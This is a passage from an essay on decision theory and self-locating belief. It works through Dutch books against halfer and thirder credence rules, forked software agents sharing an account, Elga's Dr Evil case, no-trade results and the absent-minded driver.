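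The causal thirder remains safe. Conitzer proves that in games where each choice adds a separate amount to the total, a causal thirder maximizes its expected payout as judged before the experiment, even if its runs see different things. The proof divides the expected payout into one part for each thing the agent might see. In the coloured rooms, accepting only in white contributes

¼ × 9 + ¼ × 9 − ¼ × 24 = −$1.50,

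and accepting only in black contributes the same. An agent in a white room values the bet at −$2, which is −$1.50 divided by ¾, the probability on Sunday of waking in a white room at some point. Dividing by a positive number never changes the sign, so the agent refuses exactly the bets that it would have wanted to refuse on Sunday.

The agent must know from the beginning which bets it will receive. Its choices must not affect what it later sees or what its other bets pay, and it must get the same offer whenever it has the same information.

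### Two copies running at once

The scheme doesn't depend on memory loss. Conitzer gives a version with two Beauties who share an account, which is easy to adapt to software. Suppose the market company has applied to hold a riverside market and a station market. It forks the agent and starts each copy only if the council approves that copy's market. The council approves both markets with probability 1/2, only the riverside market with probability 1/4, and only the station market with probability 1/4. Each copy knows which market it is buying for, but the copies cannot communicate.

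Before the decision, the agent makes two bets, one on behalf of each copy. Each bet costs $10 and pays $21 if the council approves only one market. Each copy that starts can then buy a contract that costs $24 and pays $33 if the council has approved both.

| | Riverside only (1/4) | Both (1/2) | Station only (1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two early bets | +$22 | −$20 | +$22 |
| Riverside copy's contract | −$24 | +$9 | not running |
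| Station copy's contract | not running | +$9 | −$24 |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 |

When the riverside copy starts, it learns that the council has approved its market. Ordinary conditionalization then gives it a credence of ½ ÷ ¾ = ⅔ that the council approved both markets. It has forgotten nothing and knows which copy it is, so the dispute between halfers and thirders doesn't arise. If it follows evidential decision theory, it expects the station copy to buy if it buys, values the contract at $4, and buys it. The station copy reasons the same way.

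One bookie dealing with both copies would know more than either of them. Conitzer avoids this by using two bookies who deal with one copy each and share an account of their own. The scheme works only if the copies can't communicate, because after a single message between them, either copy could tell whether the contract was going to pay.

A sure loss less clearly shows irrationality when two agents share it. Conitzer notes that rational players in a Prisoner's Dilemma can also reach an outcome worse for both, but those players want different things, whereas the two copies both want as much money as possible in the same account.

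### Are the two choices really connected?

An evidential agent could avoid the loss by treating its choice in a white room as no evidence about its choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this unreasonable, just as it would be absurd to see Kim being kind to a person on her left and conclude that she is kind only to people on her left. The choices might be independent in a special case, such as one where a brain scan shows that Beauty uses entirely separate parts of her brain to decide in white and black rooms. But the scan might equally show that colour has no influence on her decisions. The bets count against evidential decision theory if they produce the loss in even one such case.

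An operator can test whether the copies' answers are linked by restoring the checkpoint many times and showing the agent each version of the offer. If the answers nearly always match, an agent that believes they are independent is wrong about its own program.

The agent could instead leave the connection out of its calculation, whatever it believes. Tewolde and colleagues build this into their definition of an evidential equilibrium. When a player considers changing its response to one observation, it assumes the same change in every run where it makes exactly that observation, and no change in any other run. With this restriction, *c*(*w*) cancels again, and an evidential halfer refuses the bets in the coloured rooms.

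But the restriction can be costly when copies have separate budgets. In the rebate example, two evidential copies waived $10 each and received $30 each, because each took its own choice as evidence of the other's. If the supplier's messages carry different reference numbers, the copies no longer have exactly the same information, so under the restriction each would treat the other's choice as fixed and take the rebate. Each market would end up with $10. An agent that avoids Conitzer's bets by not treating its choice as evidence about copies that saw different messages also loses this kind of cooperation.

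### How irrelevant details change a halfer's credence

The coloured rooms closely resemble Titelbaum's Technicolor Beauty case, in which seeing red or blue paper lowers a halfer's credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/3. The second coin corresponds to Titelbaum's original coin, and waking in the grey room corresponds to sleeping through Tuesday. Some halfers reject the credence of 1/3 in Titelbaum's case. Conitzer added the grey room so that Beauty always wakes twice, which makes the credences in his case much harder to dispute.

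Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, uses a simpler case to attack the halfer formula directly. Beauty wakes on both days. On Monday she sees the result of one fair coin and on Tuesday the result of another, but she can't tell which day it is. Her credence that the two coins landed the same way should surely be 1/2, since seeing one fair coin is no evidence about whether another matches it. But if she sees heads, the remaining possibilities are heads–heads, heads–tails and tails–heads, and the halfer formula gives each a credence of 1/3. Only the first is a match, so her credence in a match falls to 1/3. Seeing tails would have had the same effect. If she then learns what day it is, only two possibilities remain, and her credence returns to 1/2.

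A bookie can make a sure profit from a causal agent that follows this formula. In each run, after the agent sees the coin but before it learns the day, the bookie gives it 34 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the coins match. After both learn the day, the bookie sells the agent an identical ticket for 49 cents. The agent loses 15 cents in each run, or 30 cents over the two days, however the coins land. A thirder's credence that the coins match stays at 1/2 throughout.

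A halfer can repair the formula by treating the present waking as a random draw from all the wakings in the actual world. Beauty is then certain to see heads if both coins landed heads, and has a 1/2 chance of seeing heads if only one did. This restores her credence of 1/2 that the coins match.

Conitzer tests the repair by supposing that the experimenters wake Beauty only on days when that day's coin landed heads. She sees heads as before, but the repaired rule now gives a credence of 1/3. Under this rule, her credence on a heads day depends on whether the experimenters would have woken her on a tails day. In the original Sleeping Beauty problem, the repaired rule gives Lewis's credence of 2/3 in heads once she learns that it is Monday, which exposes her to Draper and Pust's Dutch book.

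### When payoffs depend on both runs

These cases favour the thirder who follows causal decision theory (CDT), but the proof that this agent is safe assumes that bets pay separately. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (Korzukhin, 2020) presents a sure loss for such agents in a generalized Sleeping Beauty problem. According to *simple dutch books versus sleeping beauty halfers*, payoffs in this game do not add up separately, and an agent that keeps thinking about its choice can settle on either accepting or refusing.

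Schwarz's deal has both features and shows how such a loss arises. Saying "deal" costs $9 on heads, and on tails it brings in $6 in total if both runs say it. Combined with Sunday's bet, an agent that always says "deal" loses $1 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

Both runs count the same $6 as their own contribution. If either run says "deal", the other's choice determines whether the whole payment arrives. Their contributions therefore add up to $12, but the account receives only $6. When bets pay separately, the contributions add up to what the account receives.

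To see why the agent can settle either way, suppose it says "deal" with probability *p* in each run. Leaving aside Sunday's bet, the expected payout as judged on Sunday is

½(−9*p*) + ½(6*p*²) = 3*p*² − 4.5*p*.

This is zero at *p* = 0, falls to about −$1.69 at *p* = ¾, and rises to −$1.50 at *p* = 1. A causal thirder's estimate of the gain from saying "deal" is proportional to the slope of this curve. If *p* starts above ¾, the agent expects to gain by saying "deal" more often and ends up always saying it. If *p* starts below ¾, it ends up always refusing, which is better.

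Tewolde and colleagues prove in general that a causal thirder is stable wherever no small change in its action probabilities would raise the expected payout. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) shows that such a strategy always exists, but notes that the causal estimate is only a first-order approximation and can be badly wrong about large changes. Moving from always accepting to always refusing is the largest possible change. A causal thirder can therefore avoid the loss if it starts with the right expectation about its other run.

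Korzukhin blames causal decision theory for letting impossible outcomes influence a decision. In Schwarz's deal, two identical runs never choose differently, but the agent still considers what would happen if they did. Suppose that on tails the account would receive $3 if only one run said "deal", and still $6 if both did. Identical runs will never produce the $3 payment, but a causal thirder now values saying "deal" at ⅓ × (−9) + ⅔ × 3 = −$1 and refuses.

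Korzukhin combines this result with Briggs's Dutch book against evidential thirders to argue for halfing, since thirders lose under both causal and evidential decision theory. He also combines it with Hitchcock's Dutch book against causal halfers to argue against causal decision theory. Only evidential halfers fit both conclusions. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* also defends evidential halfing, and answers Hitchcock by rejecting causal decision theory for this problem. But evidential halfers lose in Conitzer's coloured-rooms example, unless they ignore connections between runs in which they see different things.

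Even with that restriction, they lose money on Schwarz's deal. Suppose that on heads there is one run, which is equally likely to see a white or a black screen, and on tails there are two, one seeing white and the other black. A halfer that sees either colour has credence 1/3 in heads. If it expects the run with the other colour to say "deal" and holds that choice fixed, it values saying "deal" at ⅓ × (−9) + ⅔ × 6 = $1. It therefore says "deal" and loses $1 overall whether the coin lands heads or tails.

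Conitzer warns against drawing conclusions about belief from games like these. In his three-run game, causal agents all press Right and get $100 instead of $200. If a causal agent plays this game with probability 0.99 and otherwise receives $100 each time it presses Left, it should still press Right, and it averages $99. An agent that thought the second game 99 percent likely would press Left and average $201. It would earn more only because its mistaken belief happened to offset a failure to coordinate.

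*Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* defends causal agents that lose money when paired with one another. In its example, an agent paired with another causal agent would have had an expected loss of $15 if she had left her box unopened. Opening it was the rational response to what the other agent would do, so the pair's loss does not show that either agent's values are inconsistent. This is a reasonable defence of each agent, but an operator responsible for both still has to cover their losses.

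### Offers that depend on a prediction

A bookie can also exploit a single causal agent by predicting what it will do. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes for $1 each. The buyer can take one box or neither. The day before, the seller predicted the buyer's choice and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to take. Both know her predictions are 75 percent accurate.

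Whichever box the buyer takes has a 25 percent chance of containing the money. Buying it is worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so an evidential agent declines. A causal agent treats the contents of the boxes as fixed. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be its credences that the seller predicted the first and the second box, and *p*₀ its credence that she predicted neither. The first box then contains money with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂ and the second with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These probabilities add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one is 1/2 or more. The agent expects to make at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from one of the boxes, so it buys.

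The seller can turn this expected loss into a certain one by visiting on Monday, after she has made her prediction, and offering to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The agent knows that it will otherwise buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so it pays. It loses 20 cents for certain, although it could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

The seller doesn't need to know what is in the boxes. Someone else can make the prediction and fill them, and the agent can know all the rules, so the scheme is a fair book. The scheme also works if different parties make the two decisions. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine the buyer's wife choosing on Monday. She shares his bank account, his beliefs and his causal decision theory, and she pays the 20 cents to keep him from playing. A forked copy of the purchasing agent would likewise pay to keep the other copy from playing.

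A causal theorist can reply that agents sometimes have good reason to change their plans, for example once they lose control over what a predictor will do. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that nothing like this happens between Monday and Tuesday, since the prediction is already in place. The theorist might instead say that a rational agent would toss a coin to be unpredictable. But standard causal decision theory never requires the toss, and a seller who sees that the agent is about to toss a coin can empty both boxes. One modification they discuss avoids the loss by having the agent consider several possible probabilities for the boxes' contents and judge each option by the worst of them, which leads it to decline to buy.

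### When a copy can act as the predictor

If the agent is a deterministic program, a seller who has its code can predict it perfectly. She can restore the checkpoint, show the copy Tuesday's offer, see which box it takes, and leave that box empty. The real agent then takes the same box and loses the whole dollar, so the seller no longer needs Monday's offer to make the loss certain.

The copy has to receive the same input as the real agent in every respect that affects its choice. A different time stamp, for example, could ruin the prediction if the agent uses it to choose between the boxes. The seller needs the agent's notes and instructions as well as its program, and a tent supplier wouldn't normally have them.

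Randomness makes a copy less useful for predicting the agent, but the seller can still profit unless the agent's choices are split nearly evenly. Suppose the agent always buys one of the boxes and takes its favourite with probability *f*, independently in each run. A single trial predicts the real choice with probability *f*² + (1 − *f*)², so 75 percent accuracy requires *f* to be about 0.85. If the seller runs many trials and predicts the more common choice, *f* = 0.75 is enough. She can also profit with only 55 percent accuracy by putting $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The agent would still expect at least $1.05 from one of them, but would receive 94.5 cents on average for its dollar.

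The agent may also suspect that it is the copy in the trial. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study this idea in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. An agent that may be the predictor's simulation has a causal reason to leave the $1,000, because its choice may determine whether the million goes into the box.

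An agent with the same suspicion can still lose money on the seller's two boxes. Suppose it thinks it equally likely to be the trial copy or the real buyer, and cares only about the real account. If it is sure that its other run takes the first box, it should take the second. If it is the real buyer, it finds $3 there. If it is the trial copy, its choice leads the seller to put $3 in the first box, which the real buyer then takes. Either way the account gains $2. But two identical deterministic runs can't choose different boxes, so if both reason this way, both take the second and the account loses $1. Refusing isn't stable either, because an agent that is sure its other run refuses expects to gain $1 by buying.

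### Which pairings are safe

A causal halfer who returns to 1/2 on learning that it is Monday can lose even without a bet on Sunday. In *simple dutch books versus sleeping beauty halfers*, the bookie offers a bet in every run, before anyone knows the day, that wins $10 on heads and loses $8 on tails. On Monday, after both learn the day, the bookie adds a bet that loses $11 on heads and wins $15 on tails. The agent accepts every bet and loses $1 either way. Heads gives 10 − 11 = −1, and tails gives 15 − 8 − 8 = −1 because the agent takes the first bet twice.

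The table covers each belief rule under each decision theory. Every condition in the last column assumes that the agent conditionalizes on ordinary evidence, that it knows when each offer will come, that bets pay separately, and that no offer depends on a prediction of the agent's choice. An evidential agent is "restricted" if it treats its choice as evidence only about runs with exactly the same information. Without the last two assumptions, Schwarz's deal can exploit a causal thirder or a restricted evidential halfer, and the seller with two boxes exploits every kind of causal agent.

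| Pairing | Bets that catch it | When it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Causal thirder | Korzukhin's book; the two boxes with Monday's offer | Always, under the shared assumptions |
| Causal double halfer | Hitchcock's book; the matching-coins tickets | All worlds that fit its evidence contain equally many runs with that evidence |
| Causal halfer of Lewis's kind | Hitchcock's book; Draper and Pust's book | All worlds contain the same total number of runs |
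| Evidential double halfer | Conitzer's coloured rooms | It is restricted |
| Evidential halfer of Lewis's kind | Draper and Pust's book; the coloured rooms | It is restricted, and its runs never learn anything that tells them apart |
| Evidential thirder | Briggs's book; the coloured rooms | It is restricted, and all worlds that fit its evidence contain equally many runs with that evidence |

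## Forked copies with different evidence or different interests

Most of the bets so far exploit a single agent that runs more than once and pays for everything from one account. After a fork, two agents run side by side. Each can learn things the other doesn't know, and each may have its own money to look after. But the copies first have to decide what to believe about the fork itself.

### Fissioning Fred

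In *Belief update across fission*, Schwarz (2015) imagines Fred, who lives on a planet called Sunday with two moons, Monday and Tuesday. While Fred sleeps, a machine scans and destroys his body and sends a signal to Monday, where another machine rebuilds him. If a fair coin lands tails, the signal also goes to Tuesday, and two Freds wake up. Schwarz asks what they should believe, not which of them is Fred, and compares the problem to designing intelligent amoebae that regularly split in two.

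His rule has two steps. The credence in each possible state before the fork moves to the states that succeed it, and the agent then conditionalizes on whatever it learns. If a state *v* has several successors, a fraction *τ*(*v*, *w*) of its credence goes to successor *w*, and these fractions add up to 1. Before any new evidence, the credence in *w* is

*C*(*w*) = Σ *P*(*v*) · *τ*(*v*, *w*), over states *v* before the fork.

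As Schwarz puts it, "you can't bequeath more than you own." The heads possibility has one successor, which receives its whole credence of 1/2. The tails possibility has two, which receive 1/4 each if the credence is split evenly. If Fred then learns that it is Monday, he raises his credence in heads to 2/3, as Lewis's halfer does. Schwarz accepts this result even if Fred is about to toss the coin himself that Monday.

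A case from Schwarz's blog shows the rule's advantage. Fred buys a duplication machine from a series in which half are broken. A working machine sends out one copy on the left and another on the right. A broken one sends out a single Fred, on a side he can't predict. Suppose he comes out on the left. The halfer and thirder formulas both rule out only "broken, right", so they raise his credence that the machine works from 1/2 to 2/3. They would do the same if he came out on the right. Schwarz's rule gives each of the four combinations of machine state and side 1/4, so his credence stays at 1/2.

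Schwarz supports his rule with bets on a quantum experiment, which also apply to the machine. Beforehand, Fred accepts a bet that wins $3 if he doesn't fork and loses $3 if he does. Afterwards, with credence 2/3 that he forked, he accepts a bet that wins $2 if he did and loses $4 if he didn't. Fred loses $1 either way, provided that we count only one copy's later bet after a fork.

If it includes both, Schwarz's own rule is the one that loses. Fred accepts a bet that wins $10 if he forks and loses $9 if he doesn't. Later, still giving the fork a probability of 1/2, each causal copy accepts a bet that wins $8 if there was no fork and loses $7 if there was.

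| Later credence in a fork | No fork | Fork, one copy's later deal counted | Fork, both copies' later deals counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to 2/3 | −$1 | −$1 | +$1 |
| Stays at 1/2 | −$1 | +$3 | −$4 |

Schwarz proves that his rule is safe if we count only one copy's bets, or the weighted average of the copies' bets. He treats a state with two futures as two states with one future each, then turns the later bets into conditional bets made before the fork, as Skyrms did for ordinary conditionalization. He doesn't think the loss in the last column matters. Suppose three people each make a sensible bet on a coin, and someone else defines a "group" that contains all three on tails but only two of them on heads. The group loses money either way, even though none of the three has done anything wrong.

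That is a good defence of three people who each have their own money. But a company that pays for both copies won the $10 only once, however many copies remember winning it, and it has to pay the $7 twice.

### Does a reset work like a fork?

Schwarz thinks a reset leaves the same two successors as a fork. In *Sleeping Beauty as losing track of time*, he points out that if the coin lands tails, Beauty will believe on Tuesday morning whatever she came to believe on Monday morning. Her Sunday state therefore "effectively has two epistemic successors", although they wake up one after the other in the same body. This seems right for a shared account, because two copies that each lose $7 cost the company as much as one agent that loses $7 twice.

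Schwarz notes some of the differences between forking and Sleeping Beauty. Both Freds can follow his rule exactly, but after tails the reset prevents Beauty from doing so. He therefore said in 2015 that the rule for forks did not settle Sleeping Beauty, and he needed the averaging argument of his later paper to get from that rule to an answer for her case.

The later paper adds that Schwarz thinks Beauty and Fred may have different evidence. After heads, Beauty still exists on Tuesday, asleep, so she learns something from being awake. Fred doesn't exist on Tuesday after heads, so when he wakes, his evidence arguably still supports a probability of 1/2 for heads, while Beauty's supports 1/3. It is hard to say which of them a software agent resembles, because on a Tuesday after heads its checkpoint is still on the disk but isn't running. The agent's confidence in heads shouldn't depend on whether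 a stored checkpoint counts as a sleeping agent.

### Dr Evil and his duplicate

Schwarz's rule leaves open how to divide credence between successors. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga argues that the division must be equal. Dr Evil, safe in his base on the moon, is about to destroy the Earth when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies. The Force tells him that it has built an exact duplicate of him in a replica of the base, and that the duplicate is reading the same message. The Force will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders within ten minutes. Elga concludes that Dr Evil should be only 50 percent confident that he is Dr Evil, and should surrender.

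The principle behind this covers only people in the same possible world whose experiences are indistinguishable. It doesn't require anyone to give equal credence to being a brain in a vat in some other possible world, a requirement Elga calls absurd.

His argument uses a man called Al. Researchers toss a coin with a 10 percent chance of heads and duplicate Al however it lands. Elga claims that Al's credence in heads on waking should be 10 percent, and that it should stay there if he learns that he is the original. It should also stay there if he learns only that *either* the coin landed heads and he is the original, *or* it landed tails and he is the duplicate. The last two claims give

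*P*(heads, Al) / [*P*(heads, Al) + *P*(tails, Al)] = *P*(heads, Al) / [*P*(heads, Al) + *P*(tails, duplicate)],

so "tails, Al" and "tails, duplicate" must be equally likely. With the first claim, the same follows for heads.

The third claim is the controversial one. Elga defends it by imagining that the researchers wake only Al after heads and only the duplicate after tails, and keep the other in a coma. He argues that whoever wakes up has learned nothing about the coin, because someone with exactly these memories was going to wake up anyway. But if Al began 90 percent confident that he was the original, waking up would raise his probability of heads from 10 to 50 percent. It isn't clear that Elga can rule this out without already assuming that Al is equally likely to be the original or the duplicate.

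Marcoci (2018), in *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil*, compares Elga's reasoning to the well-known mistake in the Monty Hall problem, where contestants stay with their first door because they overlook the information in the host's choice of another door. Weatherson, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that principles like Elga's treat plain ignorance as a risk with known odds, and that they tend to become incoherent in paradoxical cases.

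Elga's principle also conflicts with Schwarz's rule. Suppose identical copies of the purchasing agent are running on servers A and B, and neither can tell which it is. The operator then forks the copy on B into two, and all three copies remain indistinguishable. Elga's principle assigns a credence of 1/3 to being each of the three copies. Schwarz's rule keeps the credence in being on A at 1/2 and assigns 1/4 to being each of the two forked copies, because the fork provides no evidence about which server the agent was on before.

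If the copies share an account, those that follow Schwarz can lose money. Suppose a bookie offers each of the three copies a 49-cent ticket that pays $1 if the copy holding it is on A. Causal copies with credence 1/2 that they are on A all buy, so the account pays $1.47 and collects $1. The bookie doesn't need to know anything that the copies don't. Copies that follow Elga value the ticket at 33 cents and refuse it.

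However, Elga's principle makes some agents vulnerable to threats. Elga worries that Dr Evil could protect himself by building hundreds of duplicates and arranging to torture any that surrendered. The Force could respond with thousands, and he with millions. Elga admits he is uncomfortable with the Earth's fate depending on this "brain race". A supplier with the agent's checkpoint could similarly start 99 copies with play-money accounts and threaten to empty the account of any copy that refuses an overpriced contract. An agent that cares about "my account" will be 99 percent sure that it is one of these copies and will sign, but an agent that cares about the company's real account can ignore the threat, because losing the play money doesn't affect that account.

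### Selling to one copy and buying from the other

Suppose there are two copies, each knows which one it is, and they share an account. Both start with credence 0.5 in H, the claim that it will rain on Saturday. Each then reads a forecast that is right 80 percent of the time, and the forecasts' errors are independent. The first copy's forecast is for rain and the second's is for dry weather, so their credences in H become 0.8 and 0.2. A bookie sells the first copy a ticket that pays $1 if H is true for 75 cents, and buys an identical ticket from the second for 25 cents. Each copy expects to gain 5 cents. The tickets cancel out, so the account loses 50 cents whether or not it rains.

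Like Christensen's married couple, neither copy has made a mistake. But the bookie knew which copy to sell to and which to buy from, so it knew more than either of them. A fair scheme would use two bookies, each of whom knows only what its own copy knows. The first can sell at 75 cents whenever the first copy's forecast is for wet weather, and the second can buy at 25 cents whenever the second copy's is for dry weather, but neither can check whether the copies disagree.

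| First forecast, second forecast | Probability | Trades | Average result for the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet, wet | 34% | First copy buys | +19 cents |
| Wet, dry | 16% | First buys, second sells | −50 cents |
| Dry, wet | 16% | None | 0 |
| Dry, dry | 34% | Second copy sells | +19 cents |

The account gains 5 cents on average. The bookies still take 50 cents when the forecasts point in the direction they need, but they lose more than that when only one copy trades.

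No choice of bets would do better for them. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the copies' gains, and let *e* and *f* range over what the first and second copy might learn. Each copy accepts only bets whose expected value is at least zero given its own evidence. Under the credences they shared before the fork, the expected total is therefore

Exp(*X*₁ + *X*₂) = Σ *P*(*e*) · Exp(*X*₁ given *e*) + Σ *P*(*f*) · Exp(*X*₂ given *f*) ≥ 0.

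A sure loss would make this total negative, so there can't be one.

The argument needs each of these assumptions. If a bookie knew more than its copy, the offer would be evidence, and the copy's estimate of *X*₁ would be wrong. If the number of copies depended on H and the copies couldn't tell which they were, the dispute between halfers and thirders would return. If one copy's payout depended on the other's choice, *X*₁ would no longer be a fixed bet that the copy could value alone. The copies must also judge each bet by what it pays, as causal agents do. An evidential copy may accept a bad bet because of what accepting reveals about the other copy, as in the two-market version of Conitzer's coloured rooms.

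Economists call this a no-trade result. Morris (2020), in *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, credits Sebenius and Geanakoplos with showing in 1983 that people who care only about expected money won't bet against each other if their beliefs come from a common prior, meaning a single set of starting credences. Morris proves the converse, that if their beliefs don't fit a common prior, there is a set of bets that they would all accept, that at least one of them expects to gain from, and that needs no outside subsidy. He also shows that when people do have a common prior, an outsider who shares it and has no private information can't expect to profit from them, let alone be sure of a profit.

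Forked copies start with a common prior, but an operator can destroy it. Suppose the operator edits the copies' instructions so that, on the same evidence, one gives rain a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2. A bookie can then sell the first copy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains for 75 cents, and buy the same ticket from the second for 25 cents. Both copies will accept even if the bookie shows them the whole scheme, because each thinks the other is wrong. This book is fair, and the copies' shared account loses 50 cents every round.

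A common prior also limits how often copies can disagree. Suppose the first copy buys at 80 cents whenever its credence is 0.8, and the second sells at 20 cents whenever its credence is 0.2. Each trade breaks even on average. The account loses 60 cents when both copies trade and gains at most 20 cents when only one does. If both trade with probability *q*, then 60*q* can't exceed 20(1 − *q*), so *q* is at most a quarter, whatever evidence the copies receive. *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (2020) characterizes which patterns of disagreement are possible between two such agents, using a quantitative version of Robert Aumann's theorem that people with a common prior can't knowingly agree to disagree.

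Real customers and suppliers don't have to respect the fair-book condition. One who can write to every copy knows more than any single copy, and can learn the copies' prices by asking for quotes. In the forecast example, the copies disagree 32 percent of the time. A bookie who trades in whichever direction is profitable will take an average of 16 cents a round from copies that suspect nothing.

A copy that understood the scheme would refuse. If the bookie sells at 75 cents only when the other copy's forecast says dry, the offer reveals that forecast, and the ticket is worth 50 cents. The copies can also protect the account without changing their beliefs, by offering each trade to each other first. A ticket that one copy sells to the other for 50 cents costs the account nothing. (They could instead pool their credences, which brings problems of its own.)

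### Copies with separate purses

Copying an agent can create a conflict of interest even if its instructions stay the same. Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017) gives the example of two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries. Similarly, two copies told to maximize "the balance of your account" become rivals if the operator gives each its own account. Naming a single account in the instruction avoids this conflict.

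Suppose a bookie offers each selfish copy $1 for permission to take $2 from the other. The first copy's results are as follows, and the second copy's are the same with the roles swapped.

| | Second accepts | Second refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First accepts | −$1 | +$1 |
| First refuses | −$2 | $0 |

As with the supplier's rebates, causal and evidential decision theory disagree. Causal copies accept, so each loses $1 and the bookie makes $2. Evidential copies refuse if they think the probability that they will make the same choice is above 3/4. If the copies shared an account, neither would accept, because each acceptance would add $1 to the account and take out $2.

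Both copies can know the whole scheme. Each copy's own decision made it a dollar better off than it would otherwise have been, and its loss came from its twin's decision. Whether the bookie has exploited an agent depends on whether the two copies count as one agent.

Armstrong points out that some beliefs about a twin are self-fulfilling. If both copies believe they will choose alike and act on that belief, both refuse, which makes the belief true. If both believe they will choose differently, each expects +$1 from accepting and −$2 from refusing, so both accept and the belief turns out to be false. This favours the evidential copies, but not decisively, because the causal assumption that the other copy chooses independently also leads to behaviour consistent with it.

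The same question about interests arises in betting arguments about belief. Armstrong imagines a coin toss that results in one copy if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. On waking, each copy can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. The most a copy should pay for the coupon depends on what it cares about.

| What the copy cares about | Gain after heads, at price *x* | Gain after tails, at price *x* | Highest price |
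|---|---|---|---|
| The total for all copies, or one shared cause | −*x* | 2(1 − *x*) | £2/3 |
| The average per copy | −*x* | 1 − *x* | £1/2 |
| Itself, or whichever copy exists if there is only one | −*x* | 1 − *x* | £1/2 |
| One particular copy, which exists after heads only half the time | −*x*/2 on average | 1 − *x* | £2/3 |

The calculation uses only the coin's ordinary probability of 1/2, even though the prices of £2/3 and £1/2 match the thirder's and halfer's credences in tails. If copies that care about the average also include ten other agents that aren't betting, the highest price they will pay rises from 50 pence to about 65.

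Armstrong concludes that the Dutch books of Hitchcock and Briggs rest on an unstated assumption about how much the copies value one another. If the coin lands tails, Hitchcock's halfer wins $15 on Sunday's bet and loses $10 in each of two runs. The total across both runs is a loss of $5, but a copy that counts only Sunday's bet and its own gains $5. Armstrong takes this as a reason to ask only what the copies should do, not what their credences should be.

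A company with a single account can easily supply the missing assumption, because the gains and losses from both runs are added up in that account. Hitchcock's $5 is then a real loss, and the coupon is worth buying at up to two thirds of its face value. A firm that rents out copies of one agent to many clients can't justify the assumption this way, because its clients' gains and losses go into separate accounts. Each client may want its own copy to take a bet even if the bet loses the clients money in total.

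## Choosing one policy for all copies in advance

An operator whose copies share an account can decide before any of them runs what they should do. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to each observation a copy might make. Every copy follows the same rule, so a copy doesn't have to guess which run it is in. The ex ante optimal policy is the one that looks best before any fork or reset. At that point the agent needs credences only about what the world is like, so choosing the policy doesn't require the halfer or thirder rule.

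### Why the best policy cannot lose for certain

Let *P*(*w*) be the agent's credence in world *w* before the first fork or reset, and let *X*(*w*) be the total that the account receives in *w* if every copy follows a given policy. The policy is worth

*V* = Σ *P*(*w*)*X*(*w*).

Refusing every bet is an available policy worth 0, so the best policy is worth at least 0. If a policy lost money in every world, every *X*(*w*) would be negative, and *V* would be negative too. The best policy therefore cannot lose in every world, and neither can any other policy worth at least 0.

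The proof doesn't require each bet's payoff to be independent of the others, so it covers the games in which the pairings of belief rule and decision rule lose money. In Schwarz's deal, the best policy is to take Sunday's bet and never say "deal", which earns 50 cents on average. In Conitzer's coloured rooms, the best policy is to take Sunday's bet and refuse the rest, which earns $1 on average. The best policy is also to buy nothing from the seller who predicts which box the agent will take.

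The agent must foresee the offers, including when they will come and how they depend on its policy. Otherwise Halpern's scheme, in which the agent expects an offer in both runs but the bookie makes it only once, also works against an agent that follows a policy. Accepting appears to be worth ½ × (−20) + ½ × 20 = 0, so a few extra cents are enough to make the agent plan to accept. The operator can add an instruction to refuse any offer the plan doesn't mention, which keeps the agent safe but makes it miss some good deals.

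A shared account matters because the proof covers only the copies' total. If the copies work for different clients, the best policy may cost one client $10 for certain so that another gains $30. Refusing must also cost nothing. If someone can take money from an agent that refuses, the proof shows only that the best policy is no worse on average than refusing.

Finally, every copy has to keep to the plan when the time comes. A well-known puzzle shows why a copy might not.

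### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver planning his trip home from a bar. Turning off at the first exit takes him to a disastrous area, worth 0. The second exit leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and at each one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

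If he continues with probability *p* at each exit he reaches, he gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and ends up at the motel with probability *p*². His plan is worth

*V*(*p*) = 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

The expected value is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Always continuing gives 1, always exiting gives 0, and tossing a fair coin at each exit gives 1.25.

The driver gains by randomizing because he can face the same observation twice on one trip. Isbell proved in 1957 that when this can't happen, some policy that never randomizes does at least as well as any that does. A software agent needs fresh random numbers in each run to get this benefit. If a checkpoint includes the state of the random number generator, a restored agent will draw the same number again and make the same choice at both exits. It will then reach the motel two thirds of the time and never get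 home, so the plan will earn an average of 2/3 instead of 4/3.

### Second thoughts at the exit

Suppose the driver has adopted the best plan and now sees an exit. On average he reaches the second exit on two thirds of his trips, so a thirder's credence that this is the first is 1 / (1 + ⅔) = 3/5. A causal thirder assumes that at any other exit he will continue with probability 2/3, whatever he does now. The two actions are then worth

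exit: ⅗ × 0 + ⅖ × 4 = 8/5,

continue: ⅗ × (⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1) + ⅖ × 1 = 8/5.

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. A causal halfer would rather abandon it and continue for certain, because he is 2/3 sure that this is the first exit, which makes continuing worth 5/3 and exiting worth 4/3.

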